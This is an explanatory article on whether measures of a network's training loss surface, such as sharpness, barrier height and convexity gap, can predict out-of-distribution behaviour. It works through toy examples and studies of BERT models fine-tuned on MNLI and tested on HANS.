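# Predicting out-of-distribution generalisation from the training loss surface alone

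## What would it mean to predict behaviour on new data from the training loss surface?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make few mistakes on a fixed collection of examples. People want the trained network to work well on other examples too, including some unlike any in the collection. They usually test this by gathering such examples, labelling them and counting the network's errors. Some researchers ask whether the number of errors could instead be predicted from the training loss surface, or loss landscape, near the final weights. This surface describes how the training loss varies with the weights.

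### Weights, loss and the surface

The training loss is an average penalty. For $n$ training examples, each an input with a correct answer, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, define it as the sum of the penalties on the single examples, divided by their number:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}.$$

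Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the penalty on the $i$-th example, which grows as the network's output gets further from the correct answer. The training loss surface is $L$ as a function of $\theta$, with the examples held fixed.

The loss surface of a network with only two weights can be drawn as a landscape, with $w_1$ running east, $w_2$ running north, and the loss as altitude. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. With a squared-error penalty, the loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. The loss is 0 everywhere on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, which includes (1, 1) and (2, ½), so the low ground near these points is a curved valley rather than a pit. A second valley runs through (−1, −1). The straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses a pass at (0, 0), where the loss is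 1. Researchers call such a rise a barrier.

Real networks have far more directions. The smaller version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has about 110 million weights, and the loss surface has one dimension per weight (*Landscaper*, 2026). Every published picture is therefore a slice. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) describes the common method, which is to start from the trained weights $\theta^*$, choose two directions $\delta$ and $\eta$, and plot $L(\theta^* + \alpha\delta + \beta\eta)$ for a range of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the directions are random, the slice will very likely lie at right angles to the path that training took, according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), so a smooth picture may leave out the parts of the surface that mattered.

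The toy picture also misleads because no path of zero loss joins its two valleys, whereas in large networks a low-loss path usually exists. Huang and Deng describe separately trained solutions connected by a curved path of near-zero loss, even though the loss rises along the straight line between them. For sufficiently oversized networks of a certain type, there is a proof that all the best solutions form one connected region. Other familiar claims about the high-dimensional surface have weaker support. The idea that poor local minima become exponentially rare came from an analogy with disordered magnets, and its assumptions remain unverified for networks in practical use.

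### Familiar data, strange data and hostile data

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training set, for example more photographs from the same source, or more sentence pairs written by the same kind of crowdworker following the same instructions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution. Held-out data are labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure performance.

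For ID data, the held-out method works well and its precision is easy to compute. If a classifier's true error rate is $\epsilon$, the error rate on $n$ held-out examples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)/n}$, which is at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), about 2,500 examples bring that down to one percentage point, and halving it takes four times as many. The calculation assumes that the held-out examples represent the population of interest. If that population changes, the old held-out set still precisely estimates the error rate on the original population, which may differ from the error rate on the new one.

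There are several kinds of OOD test, and a measure that predicts performance on one may be useless for another. Under *distribution shift*, the task stays the same but the inputs change. The shift may be natural, as when a driving system trained in daylight is used at night or in rain, or it may be synthetic. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard synthetic tests, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, which corrupt or perturb the small photographs in CIFAR-10 without changing the ten object categories.

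A *diagnostic set* tests whether models rely on a suspected shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but not in general. Its makers write examples that any model relying on the shortcut will get wrong. Unlike an ordinary shifted test set, it doesn't have to degrade the input, so the examples can be short, clean sentences that a child would get right.

New data can also include *adversarial inputs*, which an attacker creates by searching for a small change to an input that makes the model err. The attacker searches over inputs with the weights fixed, whereas computing sharpness, a measure of how much the training loss rises when the weights move slightly, involves searching over weights with the inputs fixed. The computations are similar enough that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured sharpness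 with an algorithm originally designed for attacks. But resistance to small changes in the weights does not by definition bring resistance to small changes in the inputs, so any link between them has to be established by evidence.

### One hundred models with the same score

The question is pressing in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training set is MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI were learning to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They counted 2,158 training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so training on MNLI rewards the rule. Of the 261, 133 have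 a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could keep the rule and handle these examples with a second shortcut about negation.

Their diagnostic set, HANS, consists of sentence pairs built from templates, 1,000 from each. A typical pair has the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The two sentences use the same words, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Besides word overlap, HANS tests for two more specific shortcuts: accepting any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and accepting any that is a complete grammatical unit of it. When McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the pretrained language model BERT on MNLI, its accuracy on pairs with subject and object swapped was 0%.

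Later the same year, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, repeated the fine-tuning 100 times from the same pretrained BERT and on the same data. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples, both set by a random seed. On ID data from MNLI, the 100 models' accuracies ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

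On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the swapped pairs alone, it ranged from 0% to 66%, so the earlier paper's zero was partly due to chance in a single run. But on passives, such as inferring "The student stopped the doctor" from "The student was stopped by the doctor", no model scored above 4%. Still, two models that do equally well on an ordinary test could differ by 50 points on the most variable part of HANS.

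McCoy and colleagues attributed the variation to the loss surface. They conjectured that it probably has many local minima that are equally attractive to training, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches, but they did not measure the surface. Their conjecture suggests an experiment. If models that behave differently on new data sit in different regions of the surface, then something about those regions might predict the behaviour. It could be how flat the region is, how much volume it occupies, whether a barrier separates one model from another, or the path the run took to get there.

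These models date from 2019, but later models share the weakness they exposed. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, used HANS to test for it in Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model. When they fine-tuned the model on synthetic data in which word overlap always went with entailment, its accuracy on the contradicting pairs fell towards zero. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built an automatic search for shortcuts, which found word overlap and negation again in BERT without either being specified in advance. All eight large language models in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) showed the same shortcut pattern on unseen inference items. These later results show that shortcuts persist, but they do not bear on whether the loss surface can reveal them.

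### What a predictor may look at

"Without test data" can describe very different amounts of information. It helps to set the possibilities out as a ladder, from least to most.

1. **The training loss surface only.** The predictor may compute the training loss at any weights, and from that its slopes, curvature and barriers. It sees one average per setting of the weights and never how the model treats a particular example.
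2. **The training data and the model's internals.** Now it may also use outputs on single training examples, the model's confidence, its internal activations, or how strongly its loss reacts to a change in a training input.
3. **Labelled ID validation data.** These are held-out examples from the training distribution.
4. **Unlabelled target data.** The predictor sees the new inputs, and the model's answers to them, but not the correct answers.
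5. **Labelled target data.** At this point one can simply measure the accuracy.

A good forecast from the first rung would be remarkable and very useful, since it would need no knowledge of the new data. Many methods that seem to belong on that rung use more information. For example, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) grouped the 100 BERT models by the convexity gap, a measure of the barriers between pairs of models. Its main analysis uses the loss on labelled MNLI validation examples, which puts it on the third rung, but an appendix gives a version that uses the training loss alone.

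Average thresholded confidence, a well-known method for unlabelled target data, also draws on the third rung. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. One measures the model's accuracy on a labelled ID validation set, then sets a confidence threshold so that the same share of validation examples lies above it. If the model is 84% accurate, 84% of those examples must lie above the threshold. If 60% of the target examples then lie above the same threshold, the estimated target accuracy is 60%. Setting the threshold requires the labels. Importance weighting, described in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), also needs labelled reference examples. It gives more weight to those that resemble the new inputs, and it normally assumes that the relation between input and correct label has not changed.

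Some methods read only a model's weights and so seem to fall below the ladder, but developing or validating them can still require labelled data. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) reports rankings of image classifiers with an $R^2$ above 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit) from simple statistics of the weights. The work comes with a collection of 120,000 trained networks that pairs each network's weights with its accuracy, which had to be measured on labelled images. For any such method, we should therefore ask both what data it needs to score a new model and what data its designers needed to learn what the score means. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, needed no data to compute their weight statistics for hundreds of public models, but they judged those statistics against test accuracies that others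 had reported. This is a fair way to validate a measure, and it becomes a hidden use of labels only if the same accuracies are also used to choose which statistic to keep.

### Ranking models, or stating an accuracy

Deng and colleagues distinguish estimating a single fixed model's accuracy on various test sets from ranking several models on a single test set to choose among them.

The training loss surface is poorly suited to predicting a model's accuracy on new data. Sharpness and barrier height are not in units of accuracy, and converting them requires models whose accuracy is already known. Worse, a model's score on such a measure stays the same whatever data it is tested on, while its accuracy may be 84% on MNLI and 5% on part of HANS. Ranking models is less demanding, and most research on the surface attempts only that.

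The usual yardstick is a rank correlation, most often Kendall's $\tau$. Andriushchenko and colleagues use it to compare sharpness scores with test errors, two models at a time. For $M$ models it comes to

$$\tau = \frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{M(M-1)/2}.$$

Here $n_{\text{same}}$ is the number of pairs that the score and the error rank in the same order, $n_{\text{opposite}}$ is the number they rank in opposite orders, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. Suppose the claim is that a higher score goes with more errors, and four models have these invented values.

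| Model | Score | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% |
| B | 2 | 30% |
| C | 3 | 25% |
| D | 4 | 40% |

The score and the error put five of the six pairs in the same order. The exception is B and C, because C has the higher score but the lower error. So $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Perfect agreement would give 1, a complete reversal −1, and a score unrelated to the errors would give a value near 0. With no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.67 means the score orders a randomly chosen pair correctly five times in six. The coefficient depends only on the order of the values, not the distances between them, so $\tau$ would be the same if D's error were 90%.

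The quantity used to rank models also matters. Many studies use the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy, but a model with a small gap can still be inaccurate. A model with 100% training accuracy and 70% accuracy on corrupted images has a gap of 30 points. One with 80% and 60% has a gap of 20 points, so it ranks higher despite making more mistakes. Nakai and colleagues, who use the gap as their target when selecting models, caution that picking the run with the smallest gap can mean picking one with lower accuracy on both training and test data.

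## Can training data determine behaviour on other data at all?

Training data cannot settle how a model behaves elsewhere without further assumptions. A classifier with two weights is enough to show why.

### A shortcut that never fails in training

The classifier computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ from two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It outputs "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below. For example, $x_1$ could describe the bird in a photograph and $x_2$ the background, with "positive" meaning a waterbird. In the training photographs, waterbirds appear only over water and landbirds only over land, so the two features always agree, and both are ½ for a positive example and −½ for a negative one.

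Training aims for a score of 1 on positive examples and −1 on negative ones, with a squared-error penalty. The penalty comes out the same for every example, so the training loss is

$$L(w_1, w_2) = \left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} - 1\right)^2.$$

This depends only on the sum of the weights. It is zero along the whole line $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, a valley that includes (2, 0), where the classifier uses only the bird, and (0, 2), where it uses only the background.

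At test time the second feature has the opposite sign, so a positive example is (½, −½) and its score is $(w_1 - w_2)/2$. The classifier is now right exactly when $w_1$ exceeds $w_2$, so the weights (2, 0) give 100% accuracy and (0, 2) give 0%.

The usual measures of the training loss surface are identical for these two solutions. Take curvature first. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. At a minimum, a small step $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, so the Hessian $H$ describes the local shape of the valley. Here it is

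$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

at every point. Its eigenvalues, which give the curvature along its principal directions, are 1 across the valley and 0 along it.

Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss when each weight can change by at most a fixed fraction of its own size. With a fraction of 10%, the first weight of (2, 0) can move between 1.8 and 2.2 while the second stays at zero, so the loss rises to at most 0.01. For (0, 2), the weights swap roles and the maximum loss is again 0.01.

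There is also no loss barrier between the two solutions. The weights sum to 2 at every point on the straight line between them, so the loss is zero all the way. Test accuracy still drops from 100% to 0% at the midpoint.

Swapping the two weights leaves the training loss unchanged and turns one solution into the other, so the loss surface around (2, 0) is a mirror image of the surface around (0, 2). Any measure of flatness, volume or connectivity therefore has the same value at both solutions unless it treats the two weights differently. Preferring the model with the larger $w_1$ would separate them, but this rule assumes that the first feature is the reliable one. On a test set where the first feature flips instead, the rule picks the model that scores 0%.

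The course of training is equally uninformative. Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss. That slope is $(w_1 + w_2)/2 - 1$ for both weights, so each step changes them by the same amount, and $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value. The following two runs use a step size of ½.

| Step | Run A | Run B | Training loss of either run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
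| 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1.75, −0.25) | (−0.25, 1.75) | 0.0625 |
| Limit | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |

The loss curves coincide at every step, and initialisation alone decides which run succeeds at test time, even when the starting points differ by only 0.01 in each weight. A run from (0.01, 0) ends at (1.005, 0.995) and scores 100%, while a run from (0, 0.01) scores 0%. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives the general result for linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Gradient descent leaves the component of the weights that has no effect on the training predictions at its starting value.

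Testing the models on held-out in-distribution photographs would not show which one will generalise out of distribution, because the features agree on those photographs too. Inspecting the weights would reveal which feature each model uses, but not which feature will still predict the label on other data.

### When the shortcut fails occasionally

The exact tie requires that the features never disagree in training. Suppose instead that they disagree in one example per thousand, and that the first feature is correct in those cases. The loss at (0, 2) rises to 0.004 while the loss at (2, 0) stays at zero, so the right solution now has a very slightly lower loss. At the same step size, gradient descent from (0, 2) needs about 1,400 steps before $w_1$ overtakes $w_2$. In the original example, one step halved the distance to the valley.

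*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) bases the distinction on which inputs can appear in training. If every input can, and the learner chooses among finitely many candidate rules, some sample size is large enough to find the right one. If some inputs cannot appear, learning can fail even when training covers infinitely many others.

Full coverage, where every test input could also have occurred in training, does not guarantee low test error. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a two-feature model much like the one above. Its training objective differs from an ordinary loss in that it scores how compact each class is in the model's internal representation and how well the classes separate. A representation built entirely on the unreliable feature can come arbitrarily close to the best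 possible score while its test error comes arbitrarily close to 100%. The paper also tests an image model trained with this objective on Waterbirds, a real dataset in which 95% of training birds have the matching background. The model correctly classified 10.9% of waterbirds shown over land.

### The same weights on a second surface

Test data define their own loss surface over the same weights. In the two-feature example, the valley of the test surface is the line $w_1 - w_2 = 2$, which crosses the training valley at (2, 0). The point (0, 2) is at the bottom of the training valley, but its test loss is 4.

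Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, plotted the training and OOD loss surfaces of neural networks that predict properties of materials. They removed every compound containing a chosen element from the training data and used those compounds as OOD data. They then moved the trained weights along two eigenvectors of the Hessian and computed the loss on each dataset. For formation energy, a measure of a compound's stability, the mean absolute errors in electronvolts per atom were as follows:

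| Element left out | Training error | ID test error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Fluorine | 0.015 | 0.036 | 1.091 |

When iron was left out of the training data, the loss surface on OOD data still had its minimum near the trained weights, but when fluorine was left out, no minimum was visible in the plotted plane. The model trained without fluorine had slightly lower errors on familiar data than the one trained without iron, yet its OOD error was 17 times as large. Dale and colleagues chose fluorine because earlier work had found this failure. Their plot covers only a plane through two directions, so it may miss a minimum that lies elsewhere. They also needed the OOD labels to draw it, so they could use it only to diagnose the failure afterwards, not to predict it.

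### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard name. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out in-distribution data. These models may still differ on other data, even when the developer has held-out results as well as the training loss.

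The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.6$ with $D = 2$ days and $\beta = 0.2$ with $D = 10$ days both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. The model predicts that about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 15% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the initial value of $D$ determined the forecast.

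Genetics provides a close real-world counterpart to the two-feature classifier. Many neighbouring genetic variants are nearly always inherited together, so a linear predictor can use either of two such variants with almost no change in ID performance. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British data, each using a different selection of these variants. The rank correlation between the predictors' performance on British test data and on people in the "non-British" group was only 0.135.

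Deep networks that score almost the same on ID data can differ much more on shifted data. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in random seed all scored close to 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The team also extended the BERT experiment of McCoy and colleagues by varying the seed in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. Across 100 models, the rank correlation between accuracy on MNLI and accuracy on HANS was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was about 0.4 on a test with spelling errors, so ID accuracy partly predicts accuracy under some shifts.

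D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a worse situation, in which the best in-distribution model has to use the shortcut. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks help predict the training labels, so the wrong solution, which uses them, has a lower training loss than a model that ignores them.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes variation between random seeds in the statistics used to compare medical imaging models. Its simulations show that claiming one model is better than another then requires stronger evidence.

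### Accuracy under an unknown shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can, in general, determine a classifier's accuracy on out-of-distribution data. This holds even for a forecaster who knows the full training distribution, including labels, and how often each input occurs in the target data, which is far more information than a loss surface provides. Such a forecaster can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relationship between target inputs and their labels.

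To prove this, suppose two target populations contain the same inputs, but some of these inputs are more likely to be positive in one population than in the other. Take a classifier that answers "negative" on the inputs that are more likely to be positive in the first population, and "positive" on those that are more likely to be positive in the second. It makes more errors in the first population than in the second. The forecaster has the same information in both cases, so it gives the same estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them. The two-feature classifier is an example, because the unlabelled input (½, −½) is positive if the first feature kept its meaning and negative if the second did.

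Two common assumptions each restore a unique answer, but the answers differ. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays fixed. Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes while the distribution of inputs within each label stays fixed. In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu cough, as do 30% of the others. A classifier that diagnoses flu from a cough is 80% accurate. Later the share of coughing patients rises from 60% to 84%, and either kind of shift could produce the same unlabelled records. If flu has spread, this is label shift and the accuracy is now 88%. If the clinic has started to favour coughing patients at admission, it is covariate shift and the accuracy is 77%.

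A related bound from Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, covers any test that uses only data from the training range, including comparisons of training loss. Suppose one of two processes generated the data, and the two differ by a typical amount $\varepsilon$ within that range. With $n$ examples and random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a test cannot identify both processes with a probability above

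$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 10,000 examples, a noise level of 1 and a difference of 0.001, this comes to 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Outside the training range the two processes may differ as much as one likes. The bound is informative only when noise swamps the difference. With clean or plentiful data it no longer rules anything out.

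### Why a forecast may still succeed

These theorems cover every conceivable shift and classifier. The shifts and training procedures that occur in practice are a much narrower class, and a regularity can hold within it without a theorem to guarantee it. Garg and colleagues also propose average thresholded confidence, which estimated accuracy on natural variants of ImageNet to within about one percentage point on average. However, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, found that such methods generally fail on natural shifts across a wider range of datasets.

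Optimisers are also systematically biased towards some solutions. If the background feature in the two-feature example were ten times as large as the bird feature, gradient descent from zero weights would always end with the background supplying 99% of the score. One could then predict failure on the reversed test set without training the model. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses a linear classifier that doesn't need the shortcut. Early in training, gradient descent still increases the shortcut's weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In the paper's experiments, much of the classifier's reliance on the shortcut remained after long training.

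Such preferences depend on the details of training. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies linear models in which each effective weight is a product of several trainable ones. With infinitesimally small steps and a uniform start, training ends close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. With ordinary steps, the preferred solution also depends on the step size and the path taken, though only slightly when the steps are small. Even a preference for the smallest sum of absolute weights would not separate (2, 0) from (0, 2), since both sums are 2.

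The right assumption can greatly improve predictions outside the training range. Aguilar and colleagues trained the same network to reproduce a sine wave between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, once from the raw input $x$ and once from $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. Both versions had an error of 0.3% in the training range. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the version using $x$ was off by 156% and the version using $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ by 0.3%. The second version's inputs built in the assumption that the pattern repeats. If the true curve had instead been a certain polynomial that nearly matches the sine wave in the training range, the second version's predictions would have been off by 99.8%.

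A measure of the training loss surface could work in the same conditional way. Real networks lack the exact mirror symmetry of the two-feature classifier, so solutions that rely on a shortcut may sit in regions that are measurably flatter, larger or separated from the rest by a barrier. If the same architecture and optimiser produce that association repeatedly, the measure can rank new models. Some training outcomes are stable across runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pretraining runs of small language models and reports highly consistent training dynamics across seeds, with a few outliers.

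But a pattern found on one dataset need not hold on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often a verifier can prove that no small change to an input alters a model's answer, and whether seeds that do well on one test set also do well on a second. The correlation between the two test sets was always at least 0.966 for models trained on handwritten digits, but fell as low as 0.311 for models trained on Mars Frost, another image dataset.

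## Do barriers between separately trained models reveal different strategies?

The two-feature classifier has no barrier between its good solution and its bad one. Real networks might be different, so Juneja and colleagues looked for barriers among the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. For each pair of models, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss. The models fell into two groups. The loss stayed low when both models came from the same group and rose when they came from different groups. On HANS, one group made the errors typical of the word-overlap shortcut much more often than the other.

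Most of the measurements use labelled validation data, but one analysis uses only the training loss, so it directly tests whether the training loss surface can predict OOD behaviour.

### How to measure a barrier

Suppose models A and B have the same architecture and trained weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. *Linear interpolation* gives a mixed model for every number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B.$$

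A weight that is 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B becomes 0.3 at $\alpha = ¼$. The mixed models need no training, because one computes their weights directly and then their loss, as for any other point on the surface.

The *barrier height* is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the straight-line average of the two end losses:

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L(\theta_\alpha) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_A) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta_B)\big) \Big].$$

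Rahim Entezari and three co-authors introduced this formula in 2021, and it is still used, for example in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025). Others, including Kiss, Muntag and colleagues in *BUMP* (2026), subtract the plain mean of the two end losses. The two versions agree when both models have the same loss. But if the loss climbs evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, subtracting the mean gives a barrier of 0.2 even though there is no hump, while the straight-line version gives zero. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) prefers the straight-line version because it follows from the definition of a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points.

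Barrier height understates a hump if the loss dips before it. Juneja and colleagues therefore introduced the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier height on any sub-segment of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{0 \le \beta,\gamma \le 1} \mathrm{BH}(\theta_\beta, \theta_\gamma).$$

Take five equally spaced points with these invented losses:

| $\alpha$ | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
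| Loss | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Both end losses are 0.50, so the barrier height is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The sub-segment from ¼ to ¾ has end losses of 0.45 and 0.46, which average 0.455. The loss at its midpoint is 0.70, which is 0.245 higher than that average. No other sub-segment gives a larger difference, so the convexity gap is 0.245.

The barrier height can also be zero when the convexity gap is not. If the losses along the line were 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50, the barrier height would be zero, because no point on the line has a higher loss than the ends. The convexity gap would be 0.15, the height of the hump above the dips on either side. The gap is never smaller than the barrier height, because the whole line counts as one of its sub-segments.

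A similar effect to these dips occurs in image classifiers. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, paired them, and reordered the neurons of one network in each pair to match the other. In networks 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards the other network raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving the same distance in a random direction barely changed it. The gain is small and is in accuracy rather than loss, but it appeared consistently near both ends of the line between the two networks.

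Juneja and colleagues also give an exact meaning to the word "basin". An *$\epsilon$-convex basin* is a set of weights that contains every weighted average of its members and satisfies

$$L\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k w_k\Big) \le \epsilon + \sum_k \alpha_k L(w_k)$$

for any members $w_k$ and any non-negative coefficients $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. This means that the loss of a mixture never exceeds the corresponding average of the members' losses by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0$, the loss is convex in the ordinary sense throughout the basin.

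Any two models in such a basin have a convexity gap of at most $\epsilon$, because every sub-segment of the line between them lies inside the basin. Small gaps between every pair don't guarantee such a basin, because three models can have no barrier along any side of the triangle they form and still surround a hill. When Juneja and colleagues plotted the loss on planes through three models, they saw a hill in the middle even when the models came from the same group. The hill was smallest for three models that did well on HANS and largest for a mixture of models that did well and models that did badly.

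### From pairs of models to clusters

The procedure requires many runs that differ only in their random seed. For MNLI, Juneja and colleagues used the 100 existing models. They fine-tuned another 100 BERT models on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions labelled as duplicates or not. They also fine-tuned 48 on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which consists of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences from linguistics papers.

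For each pair of models, they computed the loss at $\alpha = 0, 0.1, 0.2, \dots, 1$ on the same random sample of 512 labelled examples. These 11 points define 55 sub-segments, and the largest barrier height on any of them is the pair's convexity gap. One hundred models form 4,950 pairs, whose gaps fill a 100 × 100 table.

Filling one such table took 114 GPU-hours (hours of work for a single graphics processor), compared with about 500 to train the 100 QQP models. The 48 CoLA models took about 10 GPU-hours to train and 28 to compare. The GPU time needed for comparison grows with the square of the number of models, so the method suits a batch of runs from one training recipe better than a large archive.

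The next step is *spectral clustering*, which a small invented table can illustrate.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| **B** | 0.01 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| **C** | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.02 |
| **D** | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |

A and B clearly belong together, as do C and D. With 100 models the groups may be harder to see, so the algorithm treats the table as a network in which a smaller gap makes a stronger link. It builds a matrix from these links and uses the matrix's eigenvectors to give each model a position in a new space, where strongly linked models lie close together. Then it divides the positions into clusters.

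If the two clusters have centres $c_1$ and $c_2$, a model at position $w$ in this space gets the score

$$s(w) = \lVert w - c_1 \rVert - \lVert w - c_2 \rVert.$$

The score is negative for a model closer to the first cluster's centre and positive for one closer to the second's. It reduces a table of pairwise gaps to one number per model, which can be compared with accuracy on new data. The order of the clusters is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses the sign of every score, so only the size of a correlation with this score is meaningful.

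The algorithm will also return two clusters for any collection of models when set to produce two, so one has to look for a split in the gaps themselves. Juneja and colleagues found visible blocks of connected models in the MNLI and QQP tables. They repeated the MNLI analysis with 256 examples per pair instead of 512 and got the same cluster assignments.

### Results on MNLI, QQP and CoLA

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five MNLI models with the highest overlap accuracy and the five with the lowest. Overlap accuracy is accuracy on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule fails. Models within each group connected well, but a high scorer and a low scorer usually had a barrier between them. Any barrier was unexpected, because earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that runs from the same pretrained network all end in one basin.

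The full clustering gave these averages:

| Test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | Accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| HANS, word overlap (OOD) | Accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP (ID) | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS (OOD) | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, same sources as training (ID) | MCC | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, other sources (OOD) | MCC | 0.537 | 0.576 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of pairs marked as duplicates that really are duplicates, and the share of real duplicates that the model marks. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the correlation between a model's answers and the correct ones. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

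On MNLI, the smaller cluster contains 12 models. They were half a percentage point less accurate than the other 88 on familiar data but about 20 points less accurate on HANS. Even the best of the 12 had an overlap accuracy of about 16%, below the larger cluster's mean of 30%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the average model in either cluster did worse than chance.

The clusters also leave much of the variation unexplained. The standard deviation of overlap accuracy is 11 points within the larger cluster and 3 points within the smaller. These figures and the cluster sizes imply that cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance among the 100 models. Juneja and colleagues claim only that membership accounts for "some of the heavy tail" of low scores.

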